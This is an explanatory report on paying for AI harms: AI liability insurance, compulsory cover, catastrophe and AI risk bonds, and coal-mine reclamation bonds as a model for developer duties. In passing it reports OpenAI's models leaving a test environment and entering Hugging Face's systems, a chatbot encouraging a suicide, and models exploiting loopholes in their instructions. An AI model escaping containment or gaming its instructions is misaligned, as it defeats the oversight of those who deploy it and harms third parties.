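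Specialist insurers sell policies that expressly cover AI, but only up to $25 million to $50 million per customer. Armilla, backed by Lloyd's syndicates, sells up to $25 million of cover for hallucinations, poor performance and regulatory violations. AIUC sells up to $50 million, but only to customers whose AI agents meet its own safety standard, which includes outside tests every quarter. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. It agrees on an error rate with the customer, and the policy pays out if the model exceeds it.

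Such policies mostly suit businesses that use AI. Large suits against the example developer cost $150 million on average, so even $50 million of cover would pay only a third of the cost of one. The $300 million of cover that OpenAI reportedly has would pay for two.

Larger limits are expensive. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout (2025) reports in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover might cost 6% to 10% of the limit each year. Cyber cover typically costs 0.05% to 0.5%. At those rates, $300 million of AI catastrophe cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, while the same amount of cyber cover would cost at most $1.5 million. Trout expects insurers to stop offering cover much beyond $500 million.

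The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted." According to CSIS's summary, they argue that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a dedicated market will develop, as it did for cyber risk. Insurers such as CFC and Coalition began selling explicit AI cover in 2025 and 2026 without government help, which lends this view some support.

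Abraham and Sharkey are probably right about ordinary claims. But the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, and most cyber policies still have low limits or exclude some catastrophes. Trout and colleagues think AI cover could reach billions of dollars per customer by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. For now, they also advise insurers to exclude losses that start with a failure at the company supplying the model, since one such failure could hit thousands of policies at once. This would protect insurers but leave businesses uninsured against a failure by the developer.

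### China's insurance reserves

China's government is trying to make AI insurance easier to buy. On 2 March 2026 its science and industry ministries, financial regulator and intellectual property office issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology, with AI among the priority sectors. CSIS reports that the guidelines call for a coordinated national system of risk reserves to support specialised policies, starting with pilots around Beijing, in the Yangtze River Delta and in the Greater Bay Area in the south. The state-controlled PICC, China's largest property and casualty insurer, already sells cover for claims that AI-generated content infringed someone's intellectual property or portrait rights or damaged their reputation.

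These reserves would support insurers, and CSIS describes no requirement that developers set money aside. The guidelines aim mainly to speed up the adoption of new technology. Premiums for technology insurance reportedly grew about 44% in 2025, compared with about 7% for the whole industry, but that growth came before the guidelines and was not limited to AI. The reserves could help insurers offer higher coverage limits and pay more victims, but they would make developers more careful only if insurers charged riskier developers more.

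### The case for compulsory insurance

Developers also have little incentive to buy catastrophe insurance. The example developer would never pay more than the $30 billion it has, so insurance for the next $20 billion would protect only its victims. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) therefore wants the law to require liability insurance, and presents it as a better form of the private verification that Connecticut is trying out and the FRONTIER Act would require.

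Under those schemes, a developer chooses and pays the body that checks it. The verifier wants repeat business, so it has a reason to be lenient, and the developer can shop around for the most lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks chose who rated the securities they issued. Governments could withdraw the licences of lax verifiers, but that would take expertise, and governments turned to private verifiers because they lacked it.

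An insurer has its own capital at stake. It pays more in claims than expected if it underestimates the risk and loses the customer if it overestimates it. Weil cites the precedent of Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers backed in 1894 to test electrical equipment because they had to pay for fire damage.

The government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay, without having to judge any model. Insurers would write one-year policies covering the whole developer. They would reassess the price after a new frontier training run, a release of model weights or the appearance of an unexpected capability. They would also charge more when they couldn't tell how dangerous a model was, which would give developers a reason to be open with them.

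Suppose a law made the example developer carry $2 billion of catastrophe cover. With a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, the insurer would expect to pay an average of $20 million a year in claims. If it wrongly judged the chance to be 0.5% and charged $10 million, it would lose an average of $10 million a year, whereas an auditor who made the same mistake would keep its fee.

However, the insurer would see no loss in 99 years out of 100. In those years a careless insurer would look as competent as a careful one, and could take the careful insurer's customers by charging less. Trout cites a suggestion that underwriters may underprice risks whose claims arrive years later, because their successors will bear the loss. Insurers therefore have the strongest incentive to check carefully when claims arrive often and soon.

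Weil concedes that premiums are unlikely to reflect extreme, improbable losses. An insurer could not pay for a loss far beyond its capital either, so it would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. Weil proposes making insurers disclose their risk assessments, holding them accountable for false ones, and keeping public oversight of the risks that premiums miss.

The concession matters a good deal in the example, because the insurer bears only $20 million, or 4%, of the $500 million of yearly expected harm. If the developer ran the $200 million testing programme that would halve the chance of catastrophe, the insurer would save $10 million and could cut the premium by about that much. The developer would also save $150 million of its own expected loss. These savings total $160 million, which is less than the programme costs, so compulsory cover on this scale would not persuade the developer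 to run it.

Weil answers that the precautions that reduce ordinary losses, such as tighter security and closer monitoring of agents, largely reduce extreme ones too. If the testing programme also prevented 15% of the example developer's large suits, it would save another $45 million and pay for itself. But the overlap depends on what the suits are about. Better containment might have kept OpenAI's models out of Hugging Face's systems, but it would not have stopped Anthropic from downloading pirated books or a chatbot from encouraging a user's suicide.

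Weil also argues that if a developer can't afford its premium and slows down, the system is working. That holds if the premium is close to the expected harm. But at 6% to 10% of the limit, a developer with a 1% chance of a claim would pay six to ten times its expected payout. Insurers may believe the chance is higher than 1%, or they may be charging more because they don't know what it is. In the second case, the requirement could stop some models whose benefits exceed their harm.

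### What cyber insurance did for security

The record of cyber insurance casts doubt on the claim that insurers make their customers safer. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that insurers' efforts largely failed to reduce their customers' overall cyber risk.

Cyber insurers lacked data because companies rarely had to report ransomware or espionage. Early policies mostly covered breaches of personal data, which state laws did require companies to report. Attackers kept changing their methods even after insurers had collected years of claims. Ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

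Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires, which often missed how a company had set up safeguards such as encryption. More thorough inspections might have driven customers to a competitor. So most premiums depended on a company's revenue and industry, and spending more on security often didn't lower them.

Cyber insurers could have learned from their claims which safeguards worked, but the lawyers they supplied to oversee investigations sometimes didn't want that information written down in case it came out in a lawsuit. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problems with generative AI and agents, but not with self-driving cars, whose crashes are visible and frequent enough for insurers to track. For most other AI risks, they prefer laws that require companies to report incidents, which would also give insurers better data.

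Trout views the record of cyber insurance more favourably, based on loss ratios (the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims). Insurers usually aim for 40% to 60%. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet the cyber loss ratio that year was only 32.4%. Ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the pandemic, and then fell back.

The two accounts are compatible. If an insurer charges every company of the same size the same price, its premiums can cover its total claims without giving any company a reason to improve. Trout accepts that the ratios are weak evidence of how well insurers price individual customers, and that low coverage limits and catastrophe exclusions helped keep cyber insurance profitable. The cyber record therefore supports using insurance to compensate victims of ordinary harm more than it supports using insurers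 as safety regulators.

A crude premium could still have some effect on safety. If it rises with a developer's revenue or the number of people using its models, the developer has a reason to release less, even if it has no reason to test more. Trout considers this useful because competition may push developers to release models too quickly and too widely.

### When insurers reduce harm

Insurance tends to make customers less careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's inspections, conditions and prices more than offset this carelessness.

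According to Trout, insurers put the most effort into a few large customers, and people in the industry say that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. Insurers also work harder when a loss could threaten their own survival, because they can't wait to learn the risk from claims. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for frequent, small releases sometimes made companies more careless, while cover for disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have made them more careful.

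Insurers that specialise in one industry tend to do better at making their customers safer, as do mutuals, which belong to their customers. Competition can weaken an insurer's effort, because a rival can poach a customer that the insurer has paid to make safer. Strict liability also helps, because under negligence an insurer can save money by helping its customer hide evidence or by keeping the industry's usual standard of care low.

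Frontier developers meet some of these conditions, since they are few, large and capable of catastrophic harm. But insurers have little control over criminals who misuse a model, and they deal poorly with harms that appear years later, as those from asbestos did. Trout concludes that the effect of compulsory insurance depends on its design, and contrasts a weak version with a stronger one.

| | Weak requirement | Stronger requirement |
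|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | Only the few developers at the frontier |
| Amount of cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, most of them small | Named catastrophes, which insurers cannot exclude |
| Who may sell it | Any insurer, including a captive | Highly rated insurers, but no captive that insures only its owner |

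Under the weak version, insurers would offer low limits, wait for claims data and exclude the disasters that matter most. The largest developers would use captive insurers, which have little reason to challenge the companies that own them. Captives could satisfy a rule meant only to make developers set money aside, but they would not provide the independent check that Weil and Trout want.

The stronger version calls for about four times as much cover as Trout expects insurers to sell. Trout proposes that developers form a mutual insurer, under the threat that the government will otherwise force insurers to offer the cover jointly. A mutual could return surplus premiums to its members and borrow their engineers. AIUC, Trout's employer, would gain from wider use of AI insurance but did not fund the research.

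A mutual insurer with only a few developers as members would struggle to spread the risk. Suppose five developers each bought $2 billion of cover and each had a 1% yearly chance of a full claim. Premiums that just covered the expected claims would total $100 million a year, so a single claim would use up 20 years of premiums. A flaw that led to full claims from all five developers would cost the mutual $10 billion. The mutual would need outside capital, or the right to collect more from its members after an accident.

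### How a catastrophe bond works

Insurers facing hurricanes and earthquakes get some of their outside capital from bond investors. Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil proposed in AI Frontiers that AI developers do the same. Take a $400 million bond that lasts three years and pays investors 12% a year:

1. The developer sets up a special purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity that issues the bond and holds the money.
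2. Investors such as hedge funds buy the bond for $400 million, which the vehicle keeps in safe assets that it can sell quickly.
3. The developer pays the investors $48 million a year, much as it would pay an insurance premium.
4. If no defined disaster happens in the three years, the investors get their $400 million back and have earned $144 million.
5. If a defined disaster does happen, the vehicle releases some or all of the $400 million for claims, and the investors lose that amount.

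A catastrophe bond raises the money before the disaster, so victims don't have to worry that an insurer will fail at the same time as the developer. But the bond's terms must require that the money go to victims. If the vehicle holding it paid the developer and the developer then went bankrupt, suppliers and lenders could claim a share.

Reti and Weil estimate the price of a catastrophe bond from its expected loss, the average share of their money that investors would lose each year, which they assume is 2%. Investors also want a reward for taking the risk, which Reti and Weil set at four to six times the expected loss. Past catastrophe bonds paid roughly two to five times the expected loss, with more for risks that investors understood poorly. The estimated yearly cost is therefore between 2% + (4 × 2%) = 10% and 2% + (6 × 2%) = 14% of the money raised.

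If five leading developers each paid $10 million a year, the combined $50 million would support a fund of about $350 million at an annual rate of 14%, or $500 million at 10%. Reti and Weil consider $10 million plausible because the leading developers already spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance. They think legal requirements and more confident investors could expand the market to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

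Even $5 billion would cover only a tenth of the example developer's catastrophe. If investors would somehow supply the whole $50 billion, with a 1% expected loss and the same multiples, the developer would pay 5% to 7% a year, or $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion. It would give up about as much by holding $50 billion of its own in government bonds, if it had that much. The catastrophe bond makes the full amount available from the first day. A developer that instead put $48 million a year into a trust would need more than eight years to build up $400 million, before interest.

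Under the proposal, developers that scored poorly on an independent index of safety practices would also pay a surcharge. The size of the bond limits the incentive to be safer. Even if the safest developer paid 10% and the most dangerous paid 14%, the difference on $100 million of cover would be only $4 million a year, far too little to pay for the $200 million testing programme.

An AI disaster would probably also push down the price of AI shares, so investors could lose on the bond and on their other holdings at once. Hurricanes usually have little effect on the stock market, which is much of the appeal of ordinary catastrophe bonds. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could offset this risk by betting against technology shares. They add that a lack of buyers at a plausible price would suggest that the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also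 stay away only because they found the terms unfamiliar or expected a long dispute over when the bond should pay.

### What releases the money

A bond's trigger is the condition that releases the money. Reti and Weil compare three kinds.

| Trigger | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court award | A court orders the developer to pay more than $1 billion | Follows the harm the developer legally owes | Victims may wait years |
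| Measured event | A model gains access to more than a set amount of computing power without permission | Pays quickly | May miss real harm, or pay when there is little |
| Industry-wide loss | Losses from AI across the industry exceed $5 billion | No need to prove which developer was responsible | Developers share the cost of one another's failures |

After the Hugging Face break-in, a trigger based on a model leaving its test environment and entering another company's systems could have released money within days of OpenAI's disclosure, although the harm may have been small. The same trigger would pay nothing if a chatbot gave thousands of people dangerous medical advice. A trigger based on court awards could cover both cases, but only after someone had sued and won.

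Disputes over policy wording can also take years. After the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers, which argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied. The parties settled in January 2024. A catastrophe bond that pays out when a measured event occurs avoids some of this delay only if it specifies the measurement and who will take it.

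An industry-wide trigger would have helped when Hugging Face couldn't tell whose model had attacked it. But someone would have to add up the losses, which public incident databases rarely record. Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers. A measured event would move the money into escrow, where a neutral party would hold it until a court confirmed that the developer was liable. The developer couldn't spend the money in the meantime, but victims would still have to wait for the court.

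### AI risk bonds

A separate proposal for "AI risk bonds" addresses the failures of today's systems, such as a model that keeps giving confident, wrong answers where accuracy matters, or one that finds a loophole in its instructions. Each developer would choose its own trigger before selling the bond. Accredited auditors would rate the developer's risk management, and investors would use the ratings to decide what return to demand. A neutral party would assign auditors in rotation from an approved pool so that developers couldn't choose lenient ones.

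The proposal includes a simple model of the price. An investor with $1 can buy a safe asset and get back r, or buy the bond and get back R. If the trigger is met, which has probability p, the bondholder gets nothing. The return settles where the two choices are equally attractive:

(1 − p)(1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar)

Here *a* measures how much the investor dislikes risk. If *a* is 1 and the safe asset pays 4%, a bond with a 2% chance of total loss must pay about 7.8%, and one with a 5% chance must pay about 14.1%. A developer can therefore raise money more cheaply by making its system safer. In the model, disclosing more usually lowers the cost too, because investors who know more about the system see less chance of a very bad outcome.

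In the model, a developer that writes its own trigger can also reduce p without improving anything, by choosing a trigger that almost no failure would meet. Investors keep their money when the trigger is not met, so they should accept a lower return for a narrow trigger. The proposal's supporters expect the opposite, that investors will demand a higher return if the trigger is too lenient or too narrow. Investors would object to a vague trigger, which might cost them money unexpectedly. Only the people the bond is supposed to compensate lose from a narrow trigger, and they take no part in the sale. A regulator that accepted these bonds as proof that a developer could pay would have to set the trigger itself.

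The bonds are also an expensive way to pay for frequent harms. Each bond needs enough cash behind it to cover its maximum payout, whereas an insurer can use one pool of capital to back many policies that are unlikely to pay out at the same time. The proposal describes a case in which a Brazilian court ordered Google to pay about $4,000 to a man whom its Gemini model had wrongly named as the owner of a betting site. Ordinary insurance, or the developer's own cash, could cover claims of that size more cheaply. The bonds' supporters accept that insurance should cover predictable incidents, and they would use the bonds only for failures that insurers can't predict well enough to price.

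## Posting a bond before work begins, as mines must

The bonds that American coal companies post release money when a company fails to restore the land it mined, so that a regulator can pay someone else to do it. Catastrophe bonds, by contrast, release money after a disaster. AI developers could also have duties backed by bonds, such as monitoring a model after its release and withdrawing it if it proves dangerous.

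### How a coal mine posts its bond

Congress created the procedure in the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977. A company applies for a permit with a plan to mine the land and then restore it, which the industry calls reclamation. Under the U.S. Code's *Performance bonds* section, once the regulator, usually a state agency, approves the application, the company must file a bond before it receives the permit.

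The company submits an estimate, but the regulator sets the bond, which must be large enough for the regulator to finish the reclamation plan without the company's help. The bond can therefore be much larger than the liability in the company's accounts. In mid-2016 the coal producer Peabody Energy had about $1.46 billion of reclamation bonds in the United States, about $1 billion more than its recorded liability, according to International Coal News. The bond estimates assumed that every mine closed at once and that outsiders did the work without Peabody's staff or machines. An AI regulator that based a bond on the developer's accounts could likewise end up with far too little.

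A company can bond its mine one area at a time, but it must not disturb a new area until the regulator has accepted the bond for it. If a contractor would charge $50 million to restore the first area and $30 million to restore the second, the company posts $50 million to start and another $30 million before it starts on the second. The regulator also adjusts the bond when the estimated cost changes. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives two examples in *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018). Wyoming cut one mine's bond by almost $35 million because fuel had become cheaper and the mine could share equipment with a neighbour. On Navajo land, the federal regulator asked for another $5.7 million, partly because the earlier estimate had left out the cost of bringing in equipment.

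Under the current federal rules, eCFR's *Bond and Insurance Requirements for Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation Operations*, the company gets its security back in three stages. After the company has filled in and regraded the land, the regulator may release 60% of the bond, or $30 million of the $50 million in the example. Once plants are growing, the regulator may release more, but it must keep enough to pay a contractor to replant. The company recovers the rest only after the plants have lasted five years, or ten in dry regions. Before each release, the company must advertise its application in a local newspaper for four weeks, and neighbours can object and ask for a hearing.

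If the company defaults, the regulator collects the bond and uses it to finish the work. It returns any surplus, and the company still owes any shortfall. The bond does not compensate people whom the mine injures, for whom the company must carry separate liability insurance of at least $300,000 per accident and $500,000 in total.

### Surety bonds, collateral and self-bonds

A coal company can back its promise in three main ways. GAO found that regulators held about $10.2 billion of these guarantees in 2017.

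| Type | What backs it | What happens if the company fails | Amount in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surety bond | A guarantee from a licensed surety company, which charges a fee | The surety pays the regulator or does the work | $7.8 billion |
| Collateral bond | Cash, government bonds, bank letters of credit, highly rated securities or a first claim on land | The regulator takes the collateral | $1.2 billion |
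| Self-bond | The company's own promise | The regulator has to seek its money in the bankruptcy court | $1.2 billion |

A surety bond works only if the surety can pay, and GAO heard that regulators sometimes struggled to judge a surety's finances. If a surety becomes insolvent, the mine operator has at most 90 days to find a replacement or stop mining. Collateral avoids that risk but can lose value, so regulators value it at its market price minus a margin for the cost of selling it.

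A self-bond costs a company almost nothing, because the company keeps the use of its money. To qualify, it must have operated for five years and have a credit rating of A or better, at least $10 million of tangible net worth, or at least $20 million of fixed assets in the United States. Companies that rely on net worth or fixed assets must also keep their debts within set ratios. A company's self-bonds may not exceed 25% of its tangible net worth, and if it stops qualifying, it has 90 days to provide another kind of bond.

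When the federal regulator, the Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement (OSMRE), approved these rules in 1983, it reasoned that some coal companies were financially sound enough to be unlikely to go bankrupt. The same reasoning would appeal to the largest AI developers. If the example developer's tangible net worth were $30 billion, the coal limit would let it self-bond up to $7.5 billion.

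### Three coal bankruptcies

Alpha Natural Resources went bankrupt in 2015, and Arch Coal and Peabody followed in 2016. OSMRE (2016) put the three companies' self-bonds at about $2 billion. An earlier OSMRE notice, *Petition to Initiate Rulemaking* (2016), put all self-bonds in the country at $3.86 billion.

While the companies were in bankruptcy, state regulators agreed to accept much smaller sums, which they would collect ahead of most other creditors if a company closed. The figures for Alpha and Arch come from the Associated Press and those for Peabody from Christie (2016).

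| Company | Self-bonds | Sum the states accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha (Wyoming) | $411 million | $62 million | 15% |
| Arch (Wyoming) | $486 million | Up to $75 million | 15% |
| Peabody (four states) | $1.14 billion | $176 million, for three of the states | 15% |

Wyoming told Alpha in May 2015 that it no longer qualified for self-bonding and must replace its bond. Alpha filed for bankruptcy without doing so, and the state let it keep mining without a valid bond because a working mine was more likely to pay for its own restoration than a closed one. Barba (2016) reported in *Peabody Reaches Deal With Regulators On Outstanding Reclamation Obligations* that Peabody told the court it could not keep its mines running if it had to secure the full amount. If a regulator waits until a company is in trouble before asking for security, the demand may put the company out of business.

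The financial test should have given an earlier warning. Arch had not qualified for self-bonding since 2012 but relied on a subsidiary that did, Arch Western Resources, according to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute. Wyoming approved Arch for self-bonding again in September 2015, four months before the bankruptcy, according to the American Geosciences Institute (2016). GAO says regulators miss such problems because the accounts they see cover only past finances, a subsidiary need not report on its parent's finances, and a state may not know how much a company has self-bonded elsewhere.

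None of the three companies left its cleanup to taxpayers. Alpha replaced its Wyoming self-bond about 17 months after the state's order. Peabody replaced all of its self-bonds when it left bankruptcy in 2017, mostly with about $1.26 billion of surety bonds, according to Jones Day (2017), the law firm that represented it. Courthouse News quotes the National Mining Association's reply that GAO's auditors had not named one self-bonded company that failed to restore its land. The association has a point, but the states were protected only because the companies survived. If Peabody had closed in 2016, the states would have had a firm claim to about 15 cents for every dollar it had promised.

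Coal companies also moved their obligations to other companies before going bankrupt. Macey and Salovaara (2019) calculate in *Bankruptcy as Bailout* that four large coal companies shed almost $5.2 billion of environmental and retiree liabilities between 2012 and 2017. In 2007 Peabody spun off a subsidiary, Patriot Coal, with 13% of its coal reserves and 40% of its healthcare obligations. Arch later gave Patriot 12% of its assets and 97% of its retiree and healthcare liabilities. Patriot went bankrupt in 2012 and again in 2015, eliminating the obligations.

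Lawyers often propose that bankruptcy courts pay environmental claims before other debts. Macey and Salovaara reply that this achieves little if earlier spin-offs have left the company with nothing to pay from. Surety bonds and collateral work better because the money comes from outside the company's estate, so it stays available even if the company has moved its good assets elsewhere. If an AI developer moved an old model, and the duty to look after it, into a subsidiary with few assets, a surety bond would still cover the harm, while a self-bond, backed only by the company's own promise to pay, would be worthless.

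The law on self-bonds has hardly changed. OSMRE advised states in August 2016 to accept no new ones, then withdrew the advice after a presidential order in 2017. GAO recommended in 2018 that Congress abolish them. A bill to abolish them died in committee in 2024, and GAO had found no later bill as of February 2026. Federal rules still allowed self-bonds in July 2026. An earlier GAO review of several sectors, including coal, onshore oil and gas, wind and solar power, found that federal rules allowed self-bonds only for coal. The Bureau of Land Management stopped accepting them from hard-rock mines, which dig for metals and other minerals, in 2001 after a series of similar bankruptcies.

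### Bonds that were too small

Even a bond with solid backing can fall short of the cost of restoring a mine. Between July 2007 and June 2016, regulators seized more than 450 coal mining bonds. GAO reports that the money was enough in about 52% of cases and too little in about 22%. In the remaining 26%, regulators did not yet know, since restoring a mine can take many years. Among the cases with a known result, about three in ten bonds were too small.

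Some shortfalls came from errors. In 2010 OSMRE reviewed a sample of permits in 23 states, and in ten of those states it found at least one permit whose bond it could not confirm as adequate. Pennsylvania had not used the actual size of the excavated areas in its calculations. Kentucky had left out costs such as moving equipment to the site, and it raised its minimum bonds only after OSMRE began proceedings to take over that part of its programme.

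Other shortfalls came from costs that the bonds left out. A regulator isn't allowed to approve a coal mine that it expects to pollute water for the long term, so the bond never includes money for treating that pollution. When the pollution appears anyway, the mine is often near the end of its life and the company can't afford a larger bond. In Utah, the regulator asked a company that had stopped mining and gone bankrupt to add $195,000 to its $445,000 bond, and never received the money. An AI regulator would face a similar problem if it approved a model because tests had found no dangerous ability and then left that danger out of the bond.

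### The rule the EPA dropped

The Superfund law of 1980 required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to make risky kinds of facility prove that they could pay to clean up hazardous substances, and to decide by 1983 which kinds to start with. The D.C. Circuit's *Idaho Conservation League v. Wheeler* (2019) recounts that the EPA chose hard-rock mining in 2009, after a lawsuit. The agency proposed a rule in January 2017 and dropped it in February 2018.

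The agency explained its decision in *Financial Responsibility Requirements Under CERCLA Section 108(b) for Classes of Facilities* (2018). It expected the rule to cost mining companies $111 million to $171 million a year and to save taxpayers only about $15 million. It also concluded that existing state and federal programmes already provided most of the needed protection. One example was the Golden Sunlight gold mine in Montana, where a five-yearly review in 2017 had raised the bond from $112 million to $147 million. Finally, the EPA doubted that companies could buy the guarantees. Insurers, sureties and banks had objected to a provision that let claimants collect directly from the guarantor.

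Six environmental groups sued and lost in July 2019. According to Justia's summary of *Idaho Conservation League v. Wheeler* (2019), the court accepted the EPA's view that "risk" in the statute could mean only financial risk, not danger to health or the environment. It also held that the statute did not require the agency to issue a rule for hard-rock mining. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws, but it left earlier decisions in place.

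Some of the EPA's arguments apply to AI better than others. In comparing costs, the agency counted the money the government would save, but not the illness or damage that more careful mines might have avoided. Regulators would have to decide whether to count such benefits for AI, where the harm falls mostly on private people. The argument about existing programmes is weak for AI, because developers post no comparable bonds with the states. The doubt about guarantees is stronger, because sureties have no record of how often AI developers fail in their duties. Making the bond payable only to the regulator, as coal bonds are, would at least avoid the dispute over direct claims.

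The history also suggests that a legislator should specify which industries to cover and how much to require. Congress left both to the EPA's discretion, and almost four decades after it passed the law, the first industry the EPA took up still had no rule.

### Duties an AI developer could bond

A coal regulator knows the site, the job and roughly what a contractor would charge. Harm from a model has no fixed site, and money often can't undo it. No contractor can quote a price for "keeping the model safe" or for reversing a death, so a bond cannot secure either. A bond can secure a duty if an inspector can check whether the developer has done it and someone else could do it for a fee. At least five duties come close to meeting both conditions.

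| Duty | What the regulator would pay a contractor to do | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Review user reports and automatic alerts for misuse and faults | Reports go unread for a set number of days |
| Withdrawal or repair | Cut off access to the model, or fix a stated fault | The fault remains after the regulator's deadline |
| Keeping logs | Store the records safely and answer lawful requests | An inspector finds records missing or unreadable |
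| Notifying victims | Find the people affected and tell them | The developer misses the deadline for notices |
| Running a claims desk | Receive claims, gather evidence and pass them to whoever must pay | Claims go unanswered |

The logs matter most when a victim cannot identify the model, as Hugging Face could not until OpenAI investigated. If the developer had already shut down and deleted its records, nobody could have identified the model. Storing the logs for a few years would cost little.

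A contractor can regrade a mine without the company's help, but it can't easily take over an AI model. It would need the logs, technical documents and access to the servers, and to repair the model it would also need the weights and people who understand them. A bond would therefore work only if the developer also deposited some of this material with an independent custodian. Depositing the weights would create another copy that could be stolen, so a legislator might limit the deposit to logs and documents. If the developer failed, the regulator could still have the model withdrawn, because the cloud provider can shut down the servers. But the regulator could count on a repair only if the developer's engineers were willing to work for the contractor.

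If a developer goes bankrupt, its creditors will want to sell the model rather than switch it off. Under the coal rules, a regulator does not release a mine's existing bond until it has approved a replacement. A similar rule for AI would let a buyer take over a model only after posting its own bond.

This system depends on the regulator being able to refuse permission before work begins. A coal company needs a permit to mine and must post a bond to get one. For AI, a law could require developers to file the bond a set number of days before release and forbid them to sell access without it. Fining developers for failing to file would be much weaker, particularly against a company that is running out of money.

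### A $75 million bond

Suppose the regulator asks what outside contractors would charge to carry out all five duties for one of the example developer's models, and gets these figures:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Monitoring | $8 million a year |
| Withdrawal or repair | $4 million a year |
| Logs | $2 million a year |
| Notices to victims | $1 million a year |
| Claims desk | $5 million a year |
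| Total per year | $20 million |
| Three years | $60 million |
| 25% for contingencies | $15 million |
| Bond | $75 million |

The three years would start when the developer stops offering the model, so the full $75 million would stay in place for as long as the model is on sale. If a surety charged 2% a year, the bond would cost the developer $1.5 million a year. If the developer deposited government bonds instead, it would give up the extra 6% a year that its own business earns, or $4.5 million. Either sum is small for a company with $30 billion.

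A start-up with $20 million of assets would find the bond much harder to post, because a surety would probably demand collateral that the start-up doesn't have. The bond should be smaller if the model has few users, since monitoring and claims would cost less. Some coal states run bond pools, in which a mine posts less than the full cost of restoration and pays a fee on each ton of coal. The pool covers sites its members abandon. An AI version could charge small developers a fee based on how much their models are used. But a pool attracts companies that sureties have turned away, so its fees would have to cover more failures.

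A model's bond would grow with its users, as a mine's bond grows with its acreage. If the number of users doubled and the costs of monitoring, notices and the claims desk doubled with it, the yearly total would rise from $20 million to $34 million and the bond to $127.5 million. Under a rule like the one for new coal areas, the developer would post the extra $52.5 million before opening the model to the new users. A developer that first released a model to a few customers could start with a small bond and add to it at each wider release.

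The schedule for releasing coal mining bonds would suit AI badly. A coal company can recover 60% of its bond early because regrading, the most expensive part of restoring a mine, comes first. If an AI regulator returned 60% of the $75 million after one year, it would have $30 million left to cover two more years of work costing $40 million. Returning $25 million at the end of each year would keep the bond 25% above the remaining cost.

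Three years may also be too short for the claims desk, since the EU directive generally allows claims for ten years. Running the desk for another seven years would add $35 million, or about $44 million with contingencies, and bring the bond to almost $119 million. Legislators could instead let the other four duties end after three years and transfer the claims desk to a public body that the bond pays for.

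The 25% allowance covers ordinary overruns, but it would not cover a whole category of work that the regulator had left out, as happened with water treatment at coal mines. If monitoring turned out to require a specialist security team at $20 million a year instead of $8 million, the extra $36 million over three years would be more than twice the $15 million allowance. Reviewing the bond amount every year would help more than raising the percentage, because the developer could add to its bond while it was still financially healthy.

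The bond also pays no damages to victims, because its $75 million would go to contractors. Even if victims received all of it, it would cover only 0.15% of the example developer's $50 billion catastrophe. A claims desk without funds can only record what people are owed and file their claims with an insurer or a bankruptcy court, though this preserves evidence and helps people who would not have sued on their own. Coal regulators require liability insurance alongside the bond to cover damages. An AI law would need a similar requirement, with far higher limits than the $500,000 a coal mine must carry.

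The bond gives a developer a weak reason to do the work. A developer that neglected all five duties for three years would save up to $60 million and lose up to $75 million, since a surety that pays the regulator can demand the money back from the developer. But a developer that neglected only the logs would save $6 million and might expect the regulator never to notice. The penalty therefore depends on inspections. Federal law requires regulators to inspect a coal mine about once a month, with a full inspection every quarter.

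### When the developer has published the weights

A developer cannot recall published weights, because each copy runs on its owner's computers with no connection to the developer. Deleting the download page would leave existing copies working. A bond to guarantee withdrawal would therefore cover a duty that neither the developer nor any contractor could carry out.

Some duties survive publication. The developer could still:

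- watch public reports and security forums for serious misuse of the model;
- publish a corrected version and warn users about the fault in the old one;
- ask the sites that host the files to remove a dangerous version;
- keep test results and training records, so that investigators can tell whether a harmful system came from its model;
- run a claims desk for people who believe that the model harmed them.

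These duties would probably cost less each year than the full set. Suppose they cost $12 million a year. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would keep developers of published weights liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. A bond covering those five years would come to $75 million with contingencies, the same as before, because the longer period offsets the lower yearly cost.

An end date for the bond is harder to justify for a model than for a mine. A coal regulator releases the last of the bond once the replanted vegetation has survived, but no inspection of a published model could show that the job is finished. Any date would be a compromise, and people could keep using the model long after it. A legislator could tie the date to evidence of use, such as downloads from the main hosting sites, but those figures would not include private copies.

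A developer can post a bond before publishing a model's weights to guarantee work that must happen first, such as outside testing or a trial release on its own servers, where it can still withdraw the model. If it published the weights without completing that work, it would forfeit the money. This is the most useful bond for open weights, because it applies while the developer can still decide not to publish. The bond would deter a developer only if it exceeded the gain from publishing early, so a regulator could not calculate the amount from contractors' prices alone.

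Under mining law, regulators may not approve a coal mine that they expect to pollute water for the long term, however large a bond the company offers. The equivalent for AI would be to forbid the publication of a model's weights if a regulator expected it to cause serious harm that nobody could later contain. The regulator would have to decide before the first download.

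## Nuclear power's cleanup trusts and shared accident liability

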